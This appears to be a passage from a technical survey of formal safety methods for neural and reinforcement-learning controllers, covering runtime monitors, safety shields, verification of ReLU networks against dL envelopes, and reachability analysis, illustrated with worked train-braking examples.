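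Besides the arithmetic solvers, the system still relies on some definitions that people translated between provers by hand. The sensor and actuator drivers must meet their specification. The untrusted controller must be unable to write to the sandbox's memory, since a faulty network program could otherwise overwrite the monitor. The machine code can also stop with an error if it runs out of memory.

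### Tests on a robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm/s. Its laser sensor could be off by up to 3 cm. In the model, the robot may drive only if it could travel at top speed for a whole cycle without reaching the obstacle. With a longest cycle of 220 ms, this requires 5.5 cm of clearance.

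One controller kept to the chosen speed and stopped in time, so it never violated the monitor. A deliberately faulty one sped up to 25 cm/s near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it, though the obstacle could still run into the stopped robot. The plant monitor detected the violations of the model in these tests.

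The distances fit into 32 bits, since 75 cm in micrometres needs only 20 bits. A cycle took between 180 and 220 ms, most of it spent reading the distance sensor through a Python program. The monitors were therefore not the bottleneck, although the experiment doesn't show how long evaluating a monitor takes.

These results are encouraging but come from an easy case. The model assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly, which is nearly true at 25 cm/s, where the stopping distance is about 2.5 cm, but far from true for a train at 10 m/s. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to robots that accelerate gradually and follow waypoints along curved paths. Bohrer and colleagues found that the physical assumptions held in practice, but they also found an inherent trade-off between complying with the model and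 performing well. They acknowledge that an unsafe route plan can invalidate the guarantee, just as faulty sensors or actuators can.

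## Training a learner inside a verified envelope

A shield can be in place while the network is learning to drive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes how it chooses actions to increase the total reward. Early in training its choices are close to random, so without a shield the train would overrun the stopping point many times.

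An envelope can enter this process in several ways. Take the train 20 m from the stopping point at 10 m/s, where G forbids acceleration:

- Restricted exploration lets the learner choose only among permitted actions, which here leaves braking.
- Replacement lets the learner propose anything, and a shield substitutes a permitted action when the monitor rejects the proposal.
- A reward signal lets the learner do anything but lowers its reward according to the distance to violation. The train is 0.375 m short of what G requires, so accelerating might cost 0.375 points.

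A reward signal alone does not keep the train safe, because a learner that expects to gain more than 0.375 points by accelerating will still accelerate. Restricting the learner to safe actions and replacing its unsafe ones both preserve the envelope's safety proof, as long as the plant behaves as modelled.

### When the model stops fitting

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced justified speculative control, which also covers the case where the plant does not behave as modelled. It uses a controller monitor and a model monitor. While the observed motion fits the model, the learner may choose only permitted actions. Once the motion deviates from the model, the learner may try other actions, and its goal changes from efficiency to returning to states that the model describes.

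Suppose ice makes the wheels lock under full braking, so that gentler braking would stop the train sooner. A learner confined to the envelope could never discover this, because the envelope does not include gentler braking. The proof no longer supports full braking either, because it assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². The learner can now use a distance to violation to guide its search. If the model predicts a distance of 15.75 m and the sensor measures 15.0 m, the mismatch is 0.75 m, and rewarding smaller mismatches steers the learner back towards the model.

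The safety theorem covers only the confined phase. During speculation, the learner could try a dangerous action, such as accelerating on ice. Fulton and Platzer compared several versions of the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control and report that it kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. Results from one simple simulated system are weak evidence that speculation would return a real machine to safety.

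A year later, they addressed the same weakness by using more than one model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a single accurate model is not enough for systems that work in varied environments. The learner starts with a finite set of plausible models and discards those its observations contradict.

For the train, one model might have brakes of 3 m/s² and another brakes of 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the first model's guard requires more than 25.42 m and the second's more than 20.375 m, so a train that must satisfy both guards can accelerate only if it has more than 25.42 m. Half a second of full braking distinguishes the models, since the speed falls to 8.5 m/s in the first and to 8 m/s in the second. If it falls to 8 m/s, the train can use the looser guard from then on. But if the real brakes deliver 3.5 m/s², the observation contradicts both models and the learner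 has none left.

### Learning from images

These methods assume that the monitor has the exact positions of all relevant objects. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained the learner on whole images, from which an object detector extracts the positions that the monitor needs. Because only the monitor uses these positions, the detector has to recognise obstacles but not objects that affect only the reward. When the monitor rejects an action, the shield picks a permitted one at random.

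The safety theorem assumes that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one, and the envelope includes a corresponding margin for this error. The learner chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. By a further theorem, if the learning algorithm would find the best policy without the shield, it finds the best safe policy with it.

Hunt and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In adaptive cruise control, an unshielded learner took 13,983 unsafe actions during training, while the shielded learner took none and finished with a higher reward (967 versus 529). In another task, a robot earns rewards for cleaning up, and hitting an obstacle creates more mess, so collisions can increase its reward. The unshielded learner took 3,819 unsafe actions and the shielded one took none, but neither learned to do the task well.

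The researchers call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but the assumption that the detector's error stays within ε is hard to accept. They trained the detector on synthetic images made from one picture of each object and one background. This was enough for visually simple simulations, but the error could easily exceed ε outdoors.

### One proof for many possible plants

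Later work replaced the finite set of models with a continuous range. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) represents unknown quantities in the plant model as symbols. The controller can't use the unknown values, but it can use bounds on them. An engineer proves the envelope safe once, before operation, for every value that satisfies the bounds. Measurements then tighten the bounds while the system runs, which makes the envelope more permissive without a new proof.

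Suppose the train's acceleration is a = θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. With a lower bound θ₁ and an upper bound θ₂ on θ, and an upper bound φ₂ on φ, the worst cases are:

```
weakest full braking      θ₁·B - φ₂
strongest acceleration    θ₂·A + φ₂
```

If θ lies between 0.8 and 1.1 and φ is at most 0.2, the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² and the train accelerates at no more than 2.4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the train then needs more than 26.21 m of track ahead to accelerate safely. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.02 and φ to at most 0.05, 21.53 m is enough.

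Besides the usual proof obligations, the engineer must show that any state that satisfied the invariant still satisfies it after the bounds tighten, because otherwise learning alone could make a train unsafe.

An unknown can also be a function, such as the acceleration f(x) that gravity adds at the train's position x on a track with an unknown slope. The model assumes that f never exceeds a known limit F and changes by at most k per metre. A bound measured at one place becomes less informative as the train moves on, so the program stores it in a variable y that grows at the rate kv, where v is the train's speed.

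Let F = 1 m/s² and k = 0.01 m/s² per metre. From F alone, the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², so a train moving at 10 m/s stops within 16.67 m. If f is at most 0.2 m/s² at the train's position, it can rise to at most 0.367 m/s² over those 16.67 m. The brakes then deliver at least 3.633 m/s², and the train stops within 13.76 m.

### How measurements enter the guarantee

Real measurements are noisy, so such bounds based on them hold only with some probability. Suppose the train measures f with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation σ is 0.1 m/s². The reading plus 4.75σ, or 0.475 m/s², is then an upper bound on f that fails with a probability of one in a million.

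Averaging n independent readings shrinks the noise term by a factor of √n. But older readings were taken at other places, so each needs an allowance of k times its distance from the train. With 25 readings taken 10 m away on average, the bound is their average plus 0.195, of which 0.1 is for distance and 0.095 for noise. A single reading needs 0.475. On a hillier track, where k is larger, the latest reading alone might give a better bound.

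Every such inference uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. A budget of 10⁻⁶ allows ten inferences that each fail with probability 10⁻⁷. Once the budget is used up, the shield makes no more statistical inferences. By the main theorem, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least one minus the budget. If each training episode gets its own budget, the budgets add up, so 4,000 episodes with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each have a combined failure probability of at most 0.0004.

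A learner could undermine these statistics by selecting favourable readings. If 20 independent bounds each have a 1% chance of failing, there is an 18% chance that at least one fails, and the lowest bound is the most likely to be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore let a separate policy decide which readings to combine and how much of the budget to use, but hide the measured values from it. The shield also never reuses a reading in a later control cycle. The bounds remain valid whatever this policy decides, so the policy can be learned too.

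The guarantee still depends on the assumptions about k, F and the noise. Averaging does not remove a constant sensor error, so an instrument that always reads 0.3 m/s² too low could produce a high-confidence bound that is false. Other adaptive shields use Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of unknown functions. Feng and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind these models are nearly impossible to validate by experiment. Their own limits on slope are easier to check, for example against a survey of the track.

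### Experiments with adaptive shields

Feng and colleagues compared learners with an adaptive shield, with a fixed shield based only on the initial bounds, and without a shield. All three had access to the same information about the environment. The train tasks reward stopping near a station quickly. In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge in the dark with a lamp. In the aircraft task, a plane has to avoid another that might not follow the rules of a collision avoidance system. The table shows average returns (total rewards per episode) over three training runs.

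| Task | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield | No shield | Crashes without a shield (training, testing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train on one hill | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 110.7, 1.3 |
| train, varied tracks, precise sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 102.7, 0 |
| train, varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.1 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 94.3, 0.7 |
| river | 4.2 | −5.0 | 3.9 | 325.7, 0.7 |
| aircraft | 6.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 987.0, 25.0 |

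Neither shield allowed a crash in these runs. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return that the fixed one lost. The fixed shield made the river task impossible, because the robot could never be certain enough of the bridge's position to cross. The fixed shield's return of −5.0 is the penalty for 50 steps without success. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

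In the aircraft task, the plane has two independent tests of whether the other aircraft follows the rules. Each gives a false positive with probability 10⁻⁴. The allowed probability of error is 10⁻⁷, so one positive test is not enough, but the probability that both give false positives is only 10⁻⁸. If both tests are positive, the plane can make a gentler manoeuvre.

The absence of crashes partly reflects the simulators, which match the shields' assumptions. Runs with larger budgets are more informative. For the train with a noisy sensor, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes over at least 4,000 training episodes, where the theorem would have allowed about 400. A budget of 0.001 led to 0.3 crashes on average, and budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less led to none. The return fell from 10.2 at a budget of 0.1 to 9.1 at 10⁻⁷.

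With the noisy sensor, the learned policy for combining readings earned a return of 9.1, more than the fixed schedules that combined them at every step (6.4) or every 20 steps (8.7). With the precise sensor, the learned policy also earned 9.1, slightly less than combining readings at every step (9.6).

The shields took 2.5% to 14.3% of training time, or at most 2.4 milliseconds per step. The four case studies produced 32 proof obligations, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the others in under an hour, not counting the time needed to design the models.

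### When the safety requirement changes

In all these methods, the uncertainty is about the environment. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot whose motion is known but whose safety requirement changes as it discovers obstacles. Its shields come from a search over a grid of states instead of a dL proof.

If the robot's surroundings consist of 400 grid cells, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per cell in advance. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields permit. It then removes actions that lead to dead ends, which can arise when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn in the same state.

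Obstacles beyond the robot's view could make the next shield unusable. The shield therefore treats everything out of view as an obstacle, and the robot keeps its old shield until a new one covers its current state. The safety proof for this handover holds only if obstacles do not move.

Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. This is up to five times faster than computing a new shield, but often too slow for the robot in the experiment, which is modeled as making a new decision every 0.1 s. The adaptive dL shields avoid most of this work during operation because they only update numbers in a finished formula. The grid method, however, doesn't require anyone to find an invariant. Its model describes only the states at successive time steps, whereas a dL proof also covers the motion between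 them.

### What the shield costs the learner

The effect of shielding on reward varies widely. On one hill, the adaptive shield reduced the train's reward by 1.3 points from 8.3, whereas the shield in the cruise control task with images increased the reward. Keeping a learner away from crashes can help it because it spends more of its training on behaviour worth improving.

A less visible drawback is that the learner may come to depend on the shield. When the shield of Feng and colleagues rejects an action, the fallback runs, but the training data record the learner's proposed action. Suppose the learner proposes acceleration at 20 m and 10 m/s, and the shield brakes instead. The data then show acceleration followed by a safe stop, so they don't train the network to propose a different action.

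Recording the executed action prevents this error, but the training data still don't include the result of accelerating. Penalizing each rejected proposal pushes the network toward permitted actions, but doesn't guarantee that it will choose them. Replacing rejected actions with random permitted ones, as Hunt and colleagues do, may have a similar effect, since a random permitted action is often worse than the best one.

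Adding the shield only after training avoids this reliance, but the network has then never learned to work with the shield. When Corsi and colleagues added their shields to an already trained controller, the robot sometimes got stuck.

The safety theorems and the crash-free tests both cover the learner and the shield together, so neither shows that the network is safe alone. Removing the shield after training would require a separate proof that the network outputs only permitted actions.

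## Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

A network can drive without a shield if it is proved to choose only permitted actions. According to *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, such a proof also makes it possible to use networks in systems that have no obvious fallback action. A failed proof attempt can also reveal unsafe behaviour that never shows up in a simulator.

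Teuber and colleagues developed VerSAILLE, short for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes", a method for proving that a network stays inside the envelope. It requires the network's output to satisfy the controller monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. The invariant comes from the envelope's safety proof, and ModelPlex derives the monitor.

### From one decision to infinite-time safety

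To check this requirement, a verification tool searches for a counterexample, a state in which the invariant is true but the network's decision makes the monitor false. VerSAILLE's soundness theorem states that if no counterexample exists, the envelope's safety claim also holds for the network:

```
initial condition  →  [(network; plant)*]  safe
```

For this formula to mean anything in dL, "network" has to be a hybrid program. Teuber and colleagues call this program a nondeterministic mirror. It guesses an output, tests whether the network would compute that output, and then applies it. If a network makes the train accelerate whenever d − 4v − 1 is positive, its mirror is:

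```
a⁺ := *;
?( (d - 4v - 1 > 0 and a⁺ = 2)  or  (d - 4v - 1 <= 0 and a⁺ = -4) );
a := a⁺
```

The test for a larger network contains a small formula for each of its units. Many networks use ReLU units, which return their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula for a unit with output h is:

```
(z >= 0 and h = z)   or   (z < 0 and h = 0)
```

A network computes an output for every input, so one guess always passes the test. If no guess passed in some state, the mirror would have no runs and the safety claim would be vacuously true there.

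The theorem is proved by refinement, so nobody has to apply dL's axioms to this program, which can be enormous. As with any controller that keeps to the envelope, every run of the network's system is also a run of the envelope's system. The check covers only states inside the invariant, so the proof needs an induction over the control cycles. If a cycle starts inside the invariant, the check guarantees that the network's decision is permitted, and the envelope's proof guarantees that the resulting motion ends inside the invariant.

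The theorem also covers networks with smooth units, such as the sigmoid σ, whose derivative σ(1 − σ) is a polynomial in σ. If a network is piecewise polynomial, as all ReLU networks are, an algorithm can in principle always decide whether the network passes the check.

The theorem assumes that the network verifier is sound, however, and KeYmaera X's small kernel does not protect this part of the argument.

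### When the network and the envelope use different variables

Many networks output a score for each available action rather than an acceleration, and ordinary software then picks the action with the highest score. The highway study, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, therefore adds three scores to the envelope, for braking, idling and accelerating. It then proves in KeYmaera X that the extended envelope refines the original one, apart from the new score variables.

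The invariant can also include quantities that the network never receives, such as the other car's acceleration. The study removes these from the query and proves that the shorter formula is equivalent to the original. This equivalence depends on assumptions about the surrounding software, for example that it applies the action with the highest score. Checking the network would not detect an error in that software.

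### A network with one unit

The smallest useful network for the train has a single ReLU unit. Suppose it accelerates if ReLU(d − 4v) > 0 and brakes otherwise, for speeds from 0 to 20 m/s. A counterexample is a state that satisfies all of these conditions:

```
0 <= v <= 20   and   d > v²/8            range and invariant
ReLU(d - 4v) > 0                         the network accelerates
d <= 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8            the guard forbids it
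```

The state v = 0 and d = 0.2 is one counterexample. The network accelerates because 0.2 is positive, but the guard requires more than 0.375 m. The train moves 0.25 m in one cycle, so it passes the stopping point before the next decision. The network's rule works at higher speeds. At 10 m/s, it accelerates only beyond 40 m, while the guard requires 20.375 m. Counterexamples exist only below about 0.12 m/s, so random tests could easily miss them.

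Changing the rule to ReLU(d − 4v − 1) > 0 fixes the problem. The train now accelerates only if d is more than 4v + 1, which exceeds the distance required by the guard by

```
4v + 1 - (0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8)   =   0.625 + v(26 - v)/8
```

This is positive for every speed from 0 to 20 m/s, so no counterexample exists in that range. The smallest margin is 0.625 m, for a stationary train.

### What the restricted range leaves out

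Networks often behave badly outside the range of their training data, so VerSAILLE lets engineers restrict the check to a range. The theorem then applies to a model with an extra test after the plant, here `?(v <= 20)`. This test discards every run in which the train exceeds 20 m/s, although a real train would keep moving.

The corrected network can let the train overrun the stopping point. Suppose the train is 250 m from that point and moving at 20 m/s, which is inside both the range and the invariant. The network accelerates the train for ten cycles, after which it is 125 m away and moving at 30 m/s. The network then accelerates it once more, because 125 is greater than 4 · 30 + 1. The train now has 109.75 m left but needs 120.125 m to stop, so it overruns. The theorem is still true, because the test discarded the run in which this happens.

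One remedy is to add v ≤ 19 to the guard, so that no permitted acceleration can take the train above 20 m/s. The network would then fail the check until somebody changed it to meet this limit. Another remedy is to let a shield take over before the train leaves the range.

### Why ordinary verifiers cannot answer the question

Many tools check the input-output behaviour of networks, and they can exchange problems in a common file format. A query in the standard form lists linear conditions on the inputs, all of which must hold, and alternatives for the outputs, each a combination of linear conditions. "If d is at most 15 m, the network brakes" fits this form.

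Some safety queries fit it too. In the earlier example of a car that sets its velocity directly, the network must satisfy p + Tv⁺ > 0 whenever p > 0. This is linear when T is a fixed number, and most modern verifiers can check it. The train query does not fit because the guard and the invariant contain v². Any system that needs a braking distance has the same problem.

The monitor's logical structure is another obstacle, because it often nests "and" and "or" so that different conditions on the output apply in different parts of the input space. Rewriting the monitor as a plain list of cases can produce an enormous list. For one aircraft network, Teuber and colleagues found that the logical structure alone would allow up to 39 trillion combinations.

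### How Mosaic works

To answer such a query, the Mosaic algorithm breaks it into many standard ones, passes them to an existing network verifier, and checks the suspicious results exactly. The tool N³V, called NCubeV in later work, implements Mosaic for ReLU networks.

A slightly larger network for the train shows how this works. The last network is very cautious, since at 10 m/s it accelerates only beyond 41 m. A second ReLU unit allows a closer fit to the guard:

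```
accelerate if   ReLU( d - 2v - 2 - 2.5·ReLU(v - 10) ) > 0
```

At 10 m/s, this network accelerates beyond 22 m, only 1.625 m more than the guard requires. Mosaic would check it in four steps:

1. Bound the curves with straight lines. Between 0 and 20 m/s, the guard's curve lies below the line 3.25v + 0.375, which meets it at both ends. A distance above this line is therefore always enough. The original condition stays in the query, so nothing is lost.
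2. Divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, so that the query has the standard form in each region. Teuber and colleagues call these regions azulejos, after the Portuguese tiles.
3. Use the network verifier to find every region that may contain a counterexample. At 10 m/s, the line requires 32.875 m. The network accelerates at 25 m, so this state looks unsafe.
4. Check these regions against the original curve. At 10 m/s the guard requires only 20.375 m, so accelerating at 25 m is a false alarm.

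The last step relies on the fact that, in each region the verifier returns, every ReLU unit is either always on or always off, so the network reduces to one linear function. For speeds up to 10 m/s, the second unit is off and the train accelerates if d > 2v + 2. A real counterexample there would need a distance above 2v + 2 but no greater than the guard's requirement. None exists, because the requirement minus (2v + 2) is −1.625 − v(10 − v)/8, which is negative at all these speeds. A similar calculation rules out counterexamples from 10 to 20 m/s, so the network passes.

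This exact check involves only the network's inputs, here d and v, however many units the network has. An arithmetic solver such as Z3 can often handle a formula with so few variables, but a formula describing the whole network would be far too large.

Two line segments that meet at 10 m/s would have prevented these false alarms. But more segments create more regions for the verifier to examine, so a finer approximation is not always faster.

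Dividing the inputs into regions saves work because verifiers of this kind first compute which outputs the network can produce from a set of inputs. If seven unsafe cases involve only three input regions, a simple expansion sends seven queries, and the verifier repeats much of this computation. Mosaic groups the cases by input region and sends three queries. It needed 20 queries for cruise control, where the logical structure alone would allow about 2,400 combinations, and about 19,000 for the aircraft network, where it would allow 39 trillion.

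### Completeness and its price

Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks and polynomial conditions when every input and output is bounded. It reports a network as unsafe exactly when a real counterexample exists within those bounds. One aircraft network passed only because this exact check removed false alarms.

The worst-case running time is exponential. With M comparisons in the query, N ReLU units and I inputs, it grows like

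```
2^(M + N + 2^I)
```

Encoding the whole network in one formula and applying cylindrical algebraic decomposition would instead give 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). With Mosaic, only the number of inputs has a doubly exponential effect, and a controller often has few inputs. Even so, no computer could finish the worst case for a network with 256 units and two inputs. Real queries take much less time because most units stay on or off throughout large parts of the input space, which results in far fewer regions.

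### Results for adaptive cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The smaller network has two layers of 64 ReLU units and the larger has four. Their inputs are the distance between the cars, from 0 to 100, and the relative speed, from −200 to 200, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. The network makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times what a real car can do, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about real cars.

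N³V took between 47 and 300 seconds for each network. The table gives the times for different approximation settings, where a higher setting means finer line segments.

| Approximation | Smaller network | Larger network | Larger network, retrained | False alarms removed (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65 s | 228 s | 277 s | 5,658 |
| setting 1 | 47 s | 87 s | 124 s | 1,889 |
| setting 2 | 53 s | 300 s | 70 s | 5,604 |
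| setting 3 | 92 s | 139 s | 102 s | 1,306 |

Using the coarsest approximation was faster than using none for all three networks, but finer ones had mixed effects. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the extra queries add time, and that their method of simplifying the line segments sometimes makes a finer setting less accurate. For the larger network, every setting left more than a thousand false alarms for the exact check to remove. A tool without this check could not have distinguished them from real counterexamples.

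The larger network was unsafe for about 3% of its inputs. In one simulated crash, it made a wrong decision at a distance of about 5 and a relative speed of about −25. At that speed, the car needs a distance of 3.125 to stop, but if it merely keeps its speed for one cycle, only 2.5 is left. The crash rate may differ from 3%, because a car may visit these unsafe states more or less often than others.

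Because N³V lists all unsafe regions, not just one example, the researchers could use them to train the network further. They started about 13% of the new training runs inside these regions and went through the procedure twice. The resulting network was safe except at distances below 0.08 with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They propose a backup controller that brakes in this region, so the guarantee of infinite-time safety applies to the network together with the backup. The guarantee also holds only within the chosen ranges, so it does not cover a car that falls more than 100 behind and then catches up too fast.

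General-purpose solvers could not replace N³V. Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the original and the retrained version of the larger network as one arithmetic problem, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Tool | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal, cvc5, MathSAT | timeout | timeout |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
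| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| N³V | counterexamples found in 87 s | no counterexample, 124 s |

These failures support the way Mosaic divides the work, with Z3 used for the small problems that remain. The comparison covers only one network and its retrained version, but the difference is too large to be explained by tuning.

### A sign error to avoid

The printed cruise-control envelope has inconsistent signs, so anyone reusing it should check them first. In the model, full braking is a = −B, and the relative speed v changes at the rate −a. But the guards use v + Ta for the relative speed after one cycle, which would be correct if the rate were a.

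Copying both the printed guard and the printed plant equation would produce an unsafe model. At a distance of 5 and a relative speed of −25, the guard permits a = 100. Under the plant equation, the relative speed then becomes −35 and the distance shrinks to 2, although the car needs 6.125 to stop. A proof in KeYmaera X would fail for this combination, so the mistake is probably only in the printed text. The software package published with the paper contains the KeYmaera X models. Using one sign convention throughout, for example v' = a with a = B for full braking, fixes the mistake.

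### Rounding errors

The soundness theorem applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. Suppose the train's network accelerates if ReLU(d − 4v − 0.375) > 0. This network passes the check. When the train is stationary 0.375 m from the stopping point, the exact result is 0, so the train brakes. If rounding turns this 0 into a tiny positive number, the train accelerates. Half a second later it is 0.125 m from the point and moving at 1 m/s. It needs all of that distance to stop, so it reaches the stopping point, which it must not do.

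The earlier network with d − 4v − 1 avoids this problem because its smallest margin is 0.625 m. It stays inside the envelope as long as the computed value of d − 4v − 1 is off by at most 0.625. Rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic are far smaller than this. But a small embedded processor may use coarse fixed-point numbers, and in a large network the errors can grow from layer to layer.

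*Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* describes a gap between two lines of research. Safety proofs usually assume real-number arithmetic, while methods that generate fixed-point code with a guaranteed error bound assume that the original network is safe. For the train, the margin would bridge this gap, because the safety proof would also cover any implementation with an error bound of at most 0.625.

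*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) treats the problem as a hybrid game in which Demon chooses the control actions and Angel disturbs the sensors, the actuators and the network's calculation. An envelope proved safe in this game already includes a margin for these disturbances, as the earlier train guards do for an inexact distance sensor.

Many network verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could make them miss a very small unsafe region. VeriPhy avoids the corresponding problem in its runtime monitor by braking whenever interval arithmetic leaves a comparison undecided. A network that drives without a monitor lacks this safeguard, which is a good reason to require a clear margin in the proof.

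### Larger networks and newer verifiers

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. Comparable work on infinite-time safety had not gone beyond 30 units, and other work they cite, on properties of a network's whole input space, reached about 100. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of units, but they check only tiny parts of the input space, such as small changes to a single image.

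Network verifiers have since become better at handling curved conditions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that accepts any function built from supported operations, including networks, and tries to prove that the function is positive everywhere in a box of inputs. The tool computes a linear lower bound on the function. If this bound is not positive everywhere, the tool splits the box and tries again on the smaller parts. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts at once.

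The train query can be written as such a function, because "or" corresponds to taking the larger of two numbers. For the network that accelerates beyond 4v + 1, the function is

```
F(d, v)  =  max( 4v + 1 - d ,  d - 0.5v - 0.25 - (v + 1)²/8 )
```

The first term is positive when the train brakes with room to spare, and the second when the guard permits acceleration. For speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, the two terms add up to at least 0.625, so F is at least 0.3125. Repeated splitting should therefore succeed. For the network with 0.375 in place of 1, F is 0 for a stationary train at d = 0.375. Splitting then cannot prove that F is positive, although the network is safe in real arithmetic.

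The tool can thus return "unknown" where Mosaic, given enough time, would reach a definite answer. According to Li and colleagues, methods that pass the whole problem to an arithmetic or optimisation solver usually scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. A verifier based on bounds is therefore more promising for large networks, particularly since a network with no margin would be poorly suited to real hardware anyway. Mosaic's advantage is that it lists every unsafe region, which engineers can use for retraining or to decide where a backup controller must take over.

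### The shortage of safe networks

A faster verifier does not help if the network is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe over infinite time. Six of the eight aircraft networks they examined were unsafe, as was their airship network, even though it had not crashed in a long test. The highway study also found crashes with both of its networks.

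These networks came from ordinary training, which rewards good average performance but does not enforce the envelope everywhere. A network can follow the guard almost everywhere and still fail the check, as the first train network does below 0.12 m/s. In the cruise-control experiment, retraining on counterexamples removed most of the errors, but a small unsafe region remained after two rounds.

Li and colleagues describe training methods that use the verifier from the start. Some add each counterexample to the training data. Others adjust the weights to improve the verifier's bounds directly, which is possible because the bounds are differentiable. For the train, the second approach would increase the smallest value of F, which gives the network a margin as well as a proof.

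## Computing reachable sets, and combining them with proofs

Someone must find an envelope and prove it safe before a network can be checked against it. Reachability tools need neither an envelope nor an invariant. They take a model with a specific controller, which may be a network, and compute an enclosure, a set that contains every state the system can enter during the period covered. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

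### One step at a time

A tool starts with a set of initial states and encloses every state the differential equation can reach from it at any time during a short step. The states at the end of that step become the initial set for the next. Where the enclosure meets a guard, the tool computes the intersection, applies the reset and continues in the new location.

Suppose the train decides exactly every half second and accelerates whenever G permits it. It starts at 10 m/s, somewhere between 28 and 30 m from the stopping point. G requires more than 20.375 m, so the train accelerates, and half a second later it is between 22.75 and 24.75 m away at 11 m/s. G now requires more than 23.75 m, which splits the set in two:

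| Distance at 11 m/s | Decision | Half a second later | Needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 23.75 m | accelerate | more than 18 m, at 12 m/s | 18 m |
| at most 23.75 m | brake | at least 17.75 m, at 9 m/s | 10.125 m |

The train can still stop in both cases. But if every cycle split every set in two, there would be over a thousand sets after ten cycles, so tools merge them. The smallest box around these two sets covers distances from 17.75 to 19 m and speeds from 9 to 12 m/s. It therefore includes the state where the train is 17.75 m away at 12 m/s and cannot stop in time. No run of the model enters that state, but the tool can no longer prove that the train is safe.

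A tool's answer of "proven" is therefore reliable, but "unknown" gives no information about whether the system is safe, because either an unsafe system or an enclosure that is too large can produce it (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*).

### SpaceEx and linear motion

Enclosures can grow even without guards. Under the rotation x' = y, y' = −x, the smallest upright box around an initially upright square has sides √2 times as long as the square's after an eighth of a turn. If a tool replaces the set with such a box after every eighth of a turn, the sides are 16 times too long after a full turn, although the true set is back where it started. With shorter steps, the factor rises toward e^(2π), or about 535. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

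SpaceEx is built for piecewise affine systems, in which each rate of change is a linear function of the variables plus a constant or a bounded disturbance. It limits the wrapping effect by using support functions, which give how far a set extends in any chosen direction. To find how far the turned square extends to the right, SpaceEx turns that direction back by the same angle and evaluates the original square's support function there, so it doesn't have to construct the turned square. After a full turn, the direction is the original one again, so the result is exact.

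Support functions are hard to intersect with guards, so SpaceEx also uses polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces. It varies the length of its time steps to keep each step's error below a chosen limit. Sometimes the computation reaches a fixed point, where further steps add no new states, and the safety result then holds for all time.

The train's differential equations are affine, but G contains v², so an engineer would have to approximate the guard with straight lines before SpaceEx could use it.

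### Flow* and Taylor models

For nonlinear equations, Flow* uses Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an error interval. Ábrahám's *Hybrid Systems* gives the example of approximating e^x for x between −1 and 1. The polynomial 1 + x needs an error interval of ±0.8, and adding x²/2 reduces it to ±0.3.

Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, use polynomials in the initial values and time, so that the enclosure records how each later state depends on the starting state. Suppose a train coasts against strong air drag, with v' = −v²/100 and a starting speed v₀ between 9 and 11 m/s. Enclosing its speed for half a second takes two steps:

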